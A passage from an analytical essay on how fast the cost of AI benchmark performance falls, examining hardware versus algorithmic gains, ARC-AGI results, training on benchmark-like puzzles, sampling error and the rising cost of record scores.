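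A larger problem is that arithmetic per dollar may be the wrong measure of a chip, since memory speed is often the limit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

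If chips had improved that much beyond their gains in arithmetic performance in 2024 and 2025, at no extra cost, the divisor would be about 2.3 and the algorithmic rate on both benchmarks would fall to about 2-fold a year. This is a rough low estimate, because the capacity figures cover a later period and a different kind of work, and newer chips may cost more. Still, using 2.3 changes the result much more than choosing between 1.30 and 1.43 does.

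Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues did not need the hardware correction in an earlier analysis because they compared the prices that hosts charged for old and new models at the same time, in mid-2025. Every host then had access to the same generation of chips, so hardware could not explain why a newer model was cheaper. In a regression on all the models, open-weight prices at a fixed score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 3-fold to 4-fold a year. They fell about 12-fold a year when the analysis followed only the cheapest model at each score level. These are prices per token, so they don't account for any increase in the length of answers. Input prices fell almost twice as fast as output prices, so the trend also depends on how one weights the two.

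### Does the filter create the trend?

Among all open-weight models with GPQA results, the cost of a given score fell 1.2-fold a year. Dividing that by any of the hardware rates gives less than 1, so the typical open-weight model showed no algorithmic gain. The upper end of the published interval is 1.7-fold a year, barely above the lower end of the interval for filtered models. On the mock AIME, the algorithmic gain for unfiltered models is 1.9-fold a year with the published divisor.

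Gundlach and colleagues argue that a model can be poor value on one benchmark without being badly made, because developers build models for many purposes, such as speed or skill at other tasks. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026), which tested 86 models on seven benchmarks, supports part of this. In its main comparison, only 21 of 82 set-ups were on the frontier of score and energy, while the rest typically used 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy as an alternative that scored at least as well. The worst used 27 times as much. Most open-weight models are therefore a poor guide to the best available method.

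But the same spread can distort the filtered trend. Suppose ten models with the same score come out one after another, and their costs vary randomly around a constant level. If the natural logarithm of cost has a standard deviation of 1 (a factor of about 2.7), the cheapest of the ten will typically cost about a fifth as much as the first. A filter that keeps only record lows would show a steady decline even though the models had not improved.

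Some of the filtered trend must come from this effect, but it is hard to say how much. Customers can still pay the record-low price, and a model may be cheap because its developers found a better method. The filter makes sense for estimating the cost of a benchmark score. But the filtered rate probably overstates how fast the field's methods improve, and the unfiltered rate probably understates it.

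### What "algorithmic" includes

The algorithmic rate is what remains after the other two corrections, so it includes much more than new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues count better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs as algorithmic progress. The earlier analysis also included storing numbers with fewer bits and better scheduling of requests. In Yang and Armour's tests, eight-bit versions of models used about a quarter less energy with no measurable change in score.

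The remainder also includes anything else that lowers open-weight prices, such as slower replies. One reader of the earlier analysis questioned whether the lowest open-weight price equals the cost of serving the model. Gundlach and colleagues agreed that many prices include a premium for speed, but hoped that taking the lowest price would limit the problem. If more hosts began to offer slow, cheap service during the period, the resulting price drop would count as algorithmic progress.

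Higher spending on training, which can make each answer cheaper, is probably a bigger part of the remainder. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training computation can cut the computation per answer about tenfold. It also cites 4.5-fold annual growth in the computation used to train leading models.

If developers put all of that growth into cheaper answers, the computation per answer would fall 2.1-fold to 4.5-fold a year. The threefold gain falls within that range. In practice, developers use much of the extra training to raise scores, and the small open-weight models on the cost frontier may not follow the same trend. But the calculation shows that costs per task can fall without equally fast progress in methods.

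### Checks from outside the price data

Gundlach and colleagues compare their threefold rate with a study of energy use by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, which found a 3.1-fold gain from better models with hardware held constant. That gain covers the two years from 2023 to 2025, so it is only about 1.8-fold a year, near the bottom of the interval for GPQA. It is closer to the 1.7-fold fall among the lowest-scoring models, a comparison Gundlach and colleagues also make in their conclusion.

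Studies of training give somewhat higher rates. Tadepalli lists two, one for language models and one for image recognition, in which the computation needed for fixed performance halved every eight to nine months, a 2.5-fold to 2.7-fold reduction each year. Another study, which retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, found that most of the gain between 2012 and 2023 appeared only at large scale. The part independent of scale was 2.6-fold over the whole period.

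Tadepalli combines these three rates with the 3.2-fold GPQA figure to estimate a rate of about 2.5-fold a year. The GPQA figure gets half the weight because it is the only one that concerns the use of models, though the paper acknowledges that it comes from few open-weight models over a short period. The estimate includes no new measurements. The rate matters to Tadepalli because it largely determines whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips. In the paper's simulations, knowing the rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, more than all the other inputs together.

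A direct test would run old and new models on the same machine. Yang and Armour's results suggest that the choice of machine would matter little. Moving the same models between four kinds of hardware changed their energy use by a factor of 0.5 to 2.2, but barely changed their ranking. Counting tokens would be a poor substitute for measuring energy, since it put 18% to 24% of model pairs in the wrong order.

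### How ARC-AGI compares

The cost of ARC-AGI-1 fell much faster than these trends would predict. The 588 days between o3-preview and DeepSeek V4 Flash are long enough for the following falls:

| Yearly rate | Fall over 588 days |
|---|---|
| 3.2-fold, algorithms on GPQA | about 7-fold |
| 5.3-fold, GPQA overall | about 15-fold |
| 13-fold, Epoch AI's 2026 estimate | about 62-fold |
| 31-fold, highest GPQA scores | about 250-fold |

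The cost per task actually fell about 1,340-fold from o3-preview's 6-sample run and about 228,000-fold from its 1,024-sample run. Even the smaller drop is five times what the fastest GPQA trend would give.

Part of the excess comes from starting at the top of the score range, where costs fall fastest, and from the repeated sampling in the larger run. V4 Flash's low launch price accounts for more of it. At the off-peak price from mid-August, the cost would have fallen about 570-fold from the 6-sample run, still more than twice the fastest GPQA trend.

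## Does training for the benchmark exaggerate the fall?

Costs fell faster on ARC-AGI-1 than on science, mathematics and coding benchmarks. One possible reason is that developers trained models on thousands of ARC-like puzzles. A model trained this way can recognise the common rules quickly and so needs fewer tokens or parameters to solve a new puzzle. This lowers its cost per task on ARC, but not necessarily on other tasks.

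That is a real saving for anyone who wants ARC puzzles solved. It exaggerates the fall in the cost of reasoning in general only if later models gained more from practice than o3-preview did:

measured fall = general fall × (saving from practice in the later model ÷ saving from practice in o3-preview)

If training for ARC cut a 2026 model's cost per task by a factor of ten and o3-preview's by a factor of four, the measured fall would be 2.5 times too large. If it cut both costs by the same factor, the fall would not be exaggerated.

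### Which models had practised?

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 300 of the 400 puzzles in ARC-AGI-1's public training set. ARC Prize did not test a version without that training, so outsiders don't know how much the training helped.

The released o3 is the nearest substitute. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI did not train it directly on ARC, though some indirect exposure is likely. It scored 60.8% at high effort in June 2025, 15 points below the preview's 6-sample run. But it also used at most about 62,000 tokens per task (50 cents at $8 per million tokens), less than a fifth of the preview's 335,000. Extending the preview's fitted curve down to that budget gives a score of about 70%, so the smaller budget explains roughly five of the 15 points.

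The other ten points could come from the missing ARC training, from OpenAI's tuning of the released model for chat, or from chance, since the standard error of the difference is more than six points. The preview's score rises so slowly with tokens that gaining ten points takes about 16 times as many. A modest gain from training on the benchmark can therefore look like a large fall in cost.

There is also evidence that later models were trained on ARC data. Chollet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, as ARC does. ARC Prize's prompt shows grids as arrays of digits and mentions neither ARC nor colours, so they concluded that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. They think models can now overfit to ARC without seeing the hidden answers, because the public and hidden tasks are so similar. They couldn't tell whether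 companies had done this deliberately or measure how much it helped.

A model that knows 3 means green still has to solve the puzzle. Familiarity with ARC also isn't limited to cheap models, since Deep Think cost $7.17 per ARC-AGI-1 task in the survey by Vahdati and colleagues. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) cites reports that Claude Opus 4.6 also trained on ARC-AGI-1 training data. As early as 2024, ARC Prize noted that many leading models had learned from GitHub data that included solutions to the public evaluation tasks.

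Developers can also generate unlimited new puzzles. For each of the 400 public training tasks, a project called RE-ARC provides a program that generates fresh examples of the same rule. ARC-GEN covers the same tasks with examples closer to the originals. The puzzles come with correct answers, so they suit reinforcement learning well. Such practice may not help much with unfamiliar tasks. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), small models' accuracy on familiar families of ARC tasks only weakly predicted their success on others.

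### Do models do better on public tasks?

Hiding the test tasks stops a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on similar puzzles. ARC Prize tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores to check for memorisation and leaks. An unusually wide gap suggests a model has memorised public tasks, while a gap that narrows over time may mean the semi-private tasks have leaked.

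On ARC-AGI-1, the gap between scores on public and hidden tasks is hard to interpret because the public tasks are easier. o3-preview scored 7.1 points higher on the public tasks with its smaller sample count and 4.0 points higher with its larger one. Both gaps are within the ten points that ARC Prize accepts, and far below the 22-point gap of the program that won the 2020 contest. Vahdati and colleagues found gaps of 10 to 20 points among the few systems with both scores reported. They suspected overfitting, but some of the gap must come from the difference in difficulty.

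The ARC-AGI-2 sets are closely matched, so ARC Prize accepts a gap of only three points between scores on them. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, the two-cent model, scored 61.4% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize also lists the public tasks it solved, which include 18 of the first 30 by identifier, or 60%. The standard error on 30 tasks is nine points, so a moderate gap could go undetected, but these results don't suggest that V4 Flash had memorised the public answers.

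### Do cheap models lose more on ARC-AGI-2?

Performance on a new version of the benchmark is a better test of the effect of practice. If practice raised the ARC-AGI-1 scores of cheap models more than those of expensive ones, a cheap model should score lower on ARC-AGI-2 than an expensive model with the same ARC-AGI-1 score. The table groups models by their ARC-AGI-1 scores.

| Model and setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 task |
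|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, medium effort, 2025 | 42% | 2.3% | $0.23 |
| o3, low effort, 2025 | 41% | 1.9% | $1.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 | 40% | 5.9% | $0.49 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, 2025 | 90.5% | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low effort, 2026 | 88.0% | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, max effort, 2026 | 89.0% | 61.4% | $0.04 |

In mid-2025, ARC-AGI-2 was only a few months old, so developers had little time to train on it. o4-mini cost a fifth as much as o3 and scored no lower. But a score of 2.3% means solving fewer than three of the 120 tasks, so these scores are too low to show whether cheap models lose more than expensive ones on a new benchmark.

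The overall drop is more informative. o3 at high effort fell from 60.8% on ARC-AGI-1 to 6.5% on ARC-AGI-2. In separate studies, people averaged 64% within three attempts on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks and 66% on ARC-AGI-2's test grids. Training on ARC-AGI-1 could explain why o3's score fell so much and people's didn't.

Another explanation is that ARC-AGI-2 is harder for machines in particular. Its designers removed evaluation tasks that brute-force search could solve, and Vahdati and colleagues report that the average number of steps in a rule rose from 1.3 to 2.7. If o3 had the same independent chance of getting each step right, its score would have fallen only from 60.8% to about 36%. The extra steps alone therefore don't account for the drop, but each step may also be harder.

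The evidence on cost is clearer for the later models. V4 Flash, the cheapest of them, lost 28 points from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, more than Opus 4.8 (26) but less than GPT-5.2 Pro (36). Switching from Opus 4.8 to V4 Flash cut the cost 34-fold on ARC-AGI-1 and 42-fold on ARC-AGI-2, with scores within about a point on both. If practice on ARC-AGI-1 had produced the saving, the saving should have been smaller on ARC-AGI-2. Allowing for rounding, it was 27- to 45-fold on ARC-AGI-1 and 37- to 48-fold on ARC-AGI-2, so there is no sign that it shrank.

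V4 Flash's scores also look typical for its time. On ARC Prize's list of verified scores, 11 models tested between July and October 2026 scored 87% to 91% on ARC-AGI-1. Their median ARC-AGI-2 score is 61.3%, almost exactly the same as V4 Flash's.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B is the exception. It scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the same as xAI's Grok 4.6, but only 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where Grok scored 67.1%. The ARC-AGI-2 gap is about four standard errors. An ARC-AGI-1 score can evidently overstate a small model's ability, though it doesn't seem to have done so for V4 Flash.

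This test has a serious weakness because developers could have practised for both versions. By 2026, the 1,000 public ARC-AGI-2 training tasks had been available for more than a year. The results show that the saving is not limited to ARC-AGI-1, but it could still be limited to static grid puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3, which is interactive, differs even more from that format. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and were within about two points of each other on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scored 72.4% and Inkling scored 2.6%. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 3.3% on ARC-AGI-3.

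This fits the idea that small models' skill is tied to static grids, but ARC-AGI-3 also requires exploration and memory over a long session. GPT-5.6 scored only 7.8% on it despite scoring 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. The set-up also affects scores. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra at low effort scored 17.5% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 98.0% when the test program preserved its reasoning between requests. Scores near 100% from the strongest models are good evidence that their progress goes beyond static puzzles, but they provide little evidence about the cheap models.

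### What happens when researchers change the puzzles?

In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues tested whether models that solve an ARC task can also use its rule in other ways. They gave five models the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. Besides producing the usual output grid, each model had to write a program for the rule, judge five candidate examples, invent a new example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The share of tasks on which a model passed all five extra tests was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than its score for output grids alone.

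Some of that drop is arithmetic, because a model that passes each of five independent tests 85% of the time passes all five only 44% of the time. But the models also often contradicted a rule they had already stated correctly, which is harder to explain that way.

Beger and colleagues also wrote 50 new puzzles, on which the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. If the tests were independent and equally hard, 8% would mean passing each one about 60% of the time. The models may have done worse because the new puzzles were less familiar, but the team also judged these puzzles to be harder than ARC-AGI-1, and most of the models ran at low effort.

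Scores also depend on how a puzzle is presented. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested o3 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the same format. At medium effort, o3 scored 77.1% when the grids were written as digits, compared with 73.0% for people who saw images. When o3 was given images and no software tools, it scored 5.6%.

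Some of the rules models gave depended on the digits used to represent colours. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by colour number, and removing the first two. This fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In an appendix, the team reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy on public ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 tasks fell substantially when other symbols replaced the digits. Part of its score therefore depends on the usual encoding, which would not help with most other problems.

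Recent models may also have trained on variants of ARC. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) warns of this for ConceptARC, whose tasks have been public since 2023. To measure the effect of practice on cost, a tester would need to compare V4 Flash and Opus 4.8 on both fresh puzzles and the originals. If V4 Flash's 34-fold cost advantage shrank to tenfold on the fresh puzzles at equal scores, ARC-specific practice would be a likely explanation.

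### Are cheap models weaker on unfamiliar work?

Distilled models may do well on problems like those they were trained on and worse on others. The best evidence on DeepSeek's models comes from CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It tested the April version of V4 Pro, which DeepSeek had distilled from specialist models. The table compares V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.6.

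| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (software, held out) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private, held out) | 46% | 63% |

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about level with US models released two months earlier, but it was about eight months behind on CAISI's wider set. The gaps on the two held-out tests, 16 and 17 points, are much larger than those on the popular science and mathematics tests.

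One would expect that pattern from training for familiar benchmarks, but it has other possible causes. Scores above 90% leave little room for differences, and V4 Pro also trailed by 14 points on the cybersecurity test, which CAISI does not class as held out. CAISI didn't test distillation separately either, which would require comparing the same model before and after distillation.

The weakness on ARC-AGI-2 did not last. DeepSeek's August update of V4 Pro scored 61.3% on ARC Prize's test, about 15 points above CAISI's result for the April version, although the two organisations average scores differently. The gain could come from general improvement or from training on ARC-like puzzles.

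DeepSeek's low costs extend beyond ARC. CAISI compared V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a model of similar overall ability, on problems that both solved. It found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. V4 Flash's July update also raised its score on Artificial Analysis's broad index at the same launch price, so the update was not just training for ARC.

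Costs on other benchmarks give a rough limit on the effect of practice. Measured from the 6-sample run, ARC-AGI-1's cost per task fell by a factor two to five times as large as even the fastest GPQA Diamond trend would predict, depending on which of V4 Flash's prices one uses. ARC practice could explain some or all of this extra fall, as could anything else peculiar to ARC. The extra fall would be larger if developers had also trained for GPQA, or if the typical GPQA trend were a better guide than the fastest.

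### How much can chance change the cost?

Even without any training for the benchmark, high scores on 100 tasks make cost comparisons unstable. If the tasks are a random sample, the standard error of a score is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. For V4 Flash's 89.0%, this gives √(0.89 × 0.11 ÷ 100), or 3.1 percentage points. At 98.5%, it gives only 1.2 points, so the highest scores look the most precise.

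Cost estimates are less certain when the score is near 100% than when it is near 50%. On a 100-task test, one more correct answer barely changes the odds of success at 50%, but triples them at 98.5%. The standard error of the logit, which is the natural logarithm of those odds, is 1 ÷ √(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of tasks and p is the fraction answered correctly. Dividing this error by the slope of the model's inference scaling curve, and raising ten to the power of the result, gives the error in cost as a factor.

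| Score on 100 tasks | Standard error | Error in cost, slope 0.36 | Error in cost, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 3.6-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 75% | 4.3 points | 4.4-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 89% | 3.1 points | 7.7-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 98.5% | 1.2 points | about 190-fold | 6.6-fold |

o3-preview's slope of 0.36 comes from drawing more samples, while longer reasoning typically gives a slope of about 1. On o3-preview's curve, matching V4 Flash's 89.0% would have cost about $11,000 per task. That figure drops to about $1,900 if V4 Flash's true score is one standard error lower, and rises to about $120,000 if it is one standard error higher. The implied fall to two cents per task therefore ranges from roughly 95,000-fold to 6 million-fold, before counting any uncertainty in the slope.

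Comparing two models on the same tasks removes some of this error, because an unusually easy set helps both, but results still vary between runs. GPT-5.4 passed all five *PotARCin* tests on 185 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 tasks passed in both. V4 Flash solved 18 of the 30 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at high effort and 18 at max effort, but it solved six tasks at only one of the two settings.

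Since ARC Prize reports a single run, a lucky run can set a cost record. A model with a true score of 82% has about a one-in-four chance of scoring 85% or more on 100 tasks. If ten cheap models each had that true score and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would reach 85% would be about 95%. The reported cost of reaching 85% would then fall, even though none of the ten had a true score that high.

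By November 2026, ARC-AGI-1 had almost stopped distinguishing between the best models. Ten entries on ARC Prize's list score exactly 98.5%, and none scores higher. The remaining one and a half tasks may be ambiguous or have faulty answers. On ARC-AGI-2, the same ten entries range from 89.2% to 95.8%.

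## Why does the best available score still cost so much?

New results are still expensive, and cheap ones usually match scores first reached at a higher cost. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1 for two cents per task, more than seven months after GPT-5.2 Pro had passed that score. In September 2026, a run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 55 hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. A customer who needs a fixed level of performance pays less each year, but one who always buys the best model may pay more.

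### Falling prices, rising bills

Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the cost of a fixed score falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year, explain the rise with simple arithmetic:

change in the cost of the record = growth in inference needed ÷ fall in the price of inference

Suppose inference becomes ten times cheaper, but raising the record by one percentage point takes 100 times as much inference as the old record did. The new record then costs ten times as much as the old one.

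When the inference scaling curve is flat, a small gain in score can take a hundred times as much computation. Going from 90% to 95% takes about 5.6 times as much computation with a slope of 1, which is typical of longer reasoning, but about 120 times as much with the slope of 0.36 from o3-preview's repeated samples.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-setting model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and a mock version of AIME. Those rates are rough because only seven models set records on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two benchmarks. The average cost of a benchmark run across all models stayed flat or rose over the same period. Some models cost thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified.

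### How much progress survives a fixed budget?

If record scores cost more each year, some of the progress on a benchmark comes from higher spending. To estimate how much, Gundlach and colleagues measured how fast scores rose over time, first without and then with the cost of each run in the equation. The table gives the yearly gain in score, on the logit scale, for models on the cost-versus-score frontier.

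| Benchmark | Gain per year | Gain per year at fixed cost | Share that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% |
| Mock AIME | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% |

A year after a model scored 50% on GPQA, its successor would score 79% if cost could rise freely and 66% if it could not. On the mock AIME, the corresponding scores would be 93% and 90%.

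The GPQA result depends on which models one includes. Among only the seven record setters, holding cost fixed doesn't change the trend at all. Seven models are too few to overturn a result from 53 data points, but they make the estimate of "half of GPQA progress" less certain. The SWE-bench figures come from 13 data points, and the drop from 1.10 to 0.89 is well within their margin of error.

Results under spending limits are similar. On GPQA, the best score available under a tight budget had almost stopped rising by late 2025. On the mock AIME, a 10-cent run could match what a $1 run had achieved three months before. That tenfold fall in three months is much faster than the 12-fold yearly fall in the same paper's regression, so the pace probably held for only one quarter.

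Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and coding gained more from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly make each answer more expensive. Toby Ord thinks reinforcement learning raises the cost indirectly, by making answers longer.

### Does reinforcement learning make the cost permanent?

Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), argues that reinforcement learning improves a model mainly by teaching it to use longer outputs. In one example, the trained model did somewhat better than the original at the same output length, but most of its gain came from chains of thought about 30 times as long. Ord estimates that this early training added only about 1% to the total cost of training, a one-time expense, while the longer outputs multiplied the cost of every answer by 30.

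The alternative is to keep outputs short and train the model more. This looks unattractive because Ord estimates from OpenAI's o1 chart that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning gives the same improvement as 100 times more inference. He checked the estimate against OpenAI's chart for o3, in which a 10,000-fold increase in training raised an AIME score from about 26% to 88%. He also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to match its performance, and o3 about three times as many as GPT-5. Both gaps fit his estimate if each generation used ten times as much reinforcement learning as the last.

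Tenfold increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total cost of training while it was a small part of the process. Going from o1 to o3 might have raised that cost by only 9%. But a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used as much computation for reinforcement learning as for its initial training on text. At that ratio, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by (1 + 10) ÷ (1 + 1), or 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one more inexpensive increase. After that, according to the preprint version, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, most further gains from this approach would need orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens.

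In a February 2026 reply for Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain agreed that extra inference is often better value than extra reinforcement learning, at least on tasks that a model can already solve with enough inference. He also agreed that harder tasks tend to need more steps, and that someone has to pay for those steps on every use. But he objected that the price doesn't stay high. He estimated that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and cited the threefold fall in eight months on FrontierMath.

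Denain gives the example of an AI that can build a working copy of the web interface for a complex economic model for $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At the slower, fivefold rate, it would cost $10,000 after one year and $2,000 after two.

He doubts that this can continue indefinitely. There may be a size below which a model can't be a capable general agent, however well its developers distil it. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and benchmarks may not show this.

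Much of the disagreement between Ord and Denain comes from the different costs they describe. Ord is mostly describing what the best performance costs when it first appears, and Denain what the same performance costs a year later. Ord's own token counts support Denain's case. If GPT-5 needs a third as many tokens as o3 for the same score, then more training has reduced the recurring cost of that score, even if GPT-5's best score takes a long output.

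### What does an AI agent cost per hour?

Ord extended the argument to software agents in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). He used data from METR, an organisation that measures models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes to do it, that the model completes half the time. Ord divided the budget a model needs to reach a given horizon by the length of that horizon to get an hourly rate, which he could compare with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

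At their most economical task lengths, the models cost between 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40 an hour, for o3. The rate rose steeply as tasks approached each model's horizon. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concluded that the hourly cost of the best agents was probably rising exponentially, so practical use would fall increasingly behind METR's headline trend.

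He warned that METR had estimated the OpenAI models' costs from o1's prices, so the estimates could be several times too high. This matters a lot because o3 and GPT-5 account for most of the upward trend.

A larger problem is that Ord divides METR's spending limit by a horizon of perhaps an hour and a half, although the limit has to be high enough for tasks of four hours or more. METR's chart uses the same limit for every task, and successes on those long tasks help raise a model's horizon. Based on METR's records of individual runs and market token prices, the median cost of GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours was just $1.29.

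Successful runs near a model's time horizon cost about 3% of what a person would, with no upward trend across models. Including failed runs raises that figure noticeably for o1 and o3. Capping the spending on each task at a thirty-second of the human cost barely slows progress, and the horizon still doubles about every three months. The evidence that agents are becoming more expensive relative to people is therefore weak, although the longest tasks they can do cost more in total.

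### What have later models shown?

The models of late 2026 support Denain's view on fixed scores. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, matched the score of 57 set by GPT-6 Astra less than three months earlier, at about 15% of the cost per task. Sol's list prices are exactly a fifth of Astra's for both input and output tokens, which alone would cut the cost to 20%. The further drop to 15% must come from using fewer tokens or from cheaper caching.

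Claude Fable 5.2 leads the same index with 65 points at $26.50 per task, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It costs 6.6 times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 62 at $4 per task.

Ord was right that the best performance would stay expensive, but longer outputs aren't always the reason. GPT-6 Astra cost more per task than GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's index because of its higher token price, even though its outputs were shorter. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that both new models do better on demanding work with fewer output tokens. Gundlach and colleagues' results also fit poorly with Ord's explanation. Holding cost fixed removed only 15% of the gain in mathematics, where developers have used reinforcement learning heavily. It should have removed more if reinforcement learning worked mainly through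 longer outputs.

None of this tests Ord's forecast that reinforcement learning would soon become too expensive to scale up. Testing it would require knowing how much computation companies have used for reinforcement learning since 2025, and the leading companies don't publish that figure.

### The games of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 shows what happens to costs when a benchmark is new and difficult. Its tasks are small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each game has several levels, which combine the same mechanics in harder ways. *Schema* (2026), a paper about an agent that writes programs to model unfamiliar games, lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The public games have 183 levels, or about seven each.

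A player's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with people who are new to the game. Later levels count for more. The penalty for using more actions than the human baseline is quadratic, so a player that takes twice as many gets about a quarter of the credit for a level. A model can therefore finish many levels and still score poorly. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set.

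The *ARC-AGI-3* paper uses the number of actions as a single measure of efficiency, meant to stand in for time, data, computation and risk. But the score doesn't count the computation behind each action. A model that writes 100,000 tokens before moving one square loses no points for them, even though they raise the cost of the run.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The table gives scores on the semi-private games. A dash means that the cost is unknown.

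| Date | Model | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | about $10,000 |
| Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | – |

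Research & Development World reports that Opus 4.6 led the ranking at launch with 0.5% and that the models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored close to zero. GPT-5.5 later reached 0.4%. Six months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra, in a run at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

Astra's best run cost about twice as much as Opus 4.8's, but it raised the record score from 1.5% to 99.9%. That is a much better return on extra spending than o3-preview got from repeated sampling.

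At $340, one of Astra's games cost about 17,000 times as much as one of DeepSeek V4 Flash's two-cent ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Each of Astra's output tokens cost about 180 times as much as DeepSeek's. If output tokens made up the entire bill, Astra used about 6.8 million of them per game, roughly 100 times as many as DeepSeek used per puzzle. In practice, much of the bill was probably for input, which the model has to process again after every move.

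### Why did more effort cost less?

On the older puzzles, a higher effort setting nearly always raises the cost. ARC Prize found the reverse on ARC-AGI-3. Its table for GPT-6 Astra covers two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the game grid, passes its moves to the game and controls what it remembers.

| Effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
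| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The cost of a game is the number of actions multiplied by the cost per action. More effort makes the model think longer, which raises the cost per action. But a model that has worked out the rules wastes fewer moves, and each avoided move saves a model call. With the standard harness, going from medium to max effort cut the total cost by 46%. If max effort doubled the cost per action, the number of actions must have fallen by almost three-quarters.

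Raising the effort saves less money with the adapter, because Astra plays well with it at every effort level. Going from medium to max effort cut the cost by only 10%, and the scores are too close together to rank.

When a task has many steps and mistakes are expensive, the setting that costs the least per step can cost the most for the whole task. A setting that costs more per step can save money by finishing in fewer moves, but an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has no sequence of moves to shorten.

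### What does the harness change?

With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter replaces the older parts with a summary (compaction).

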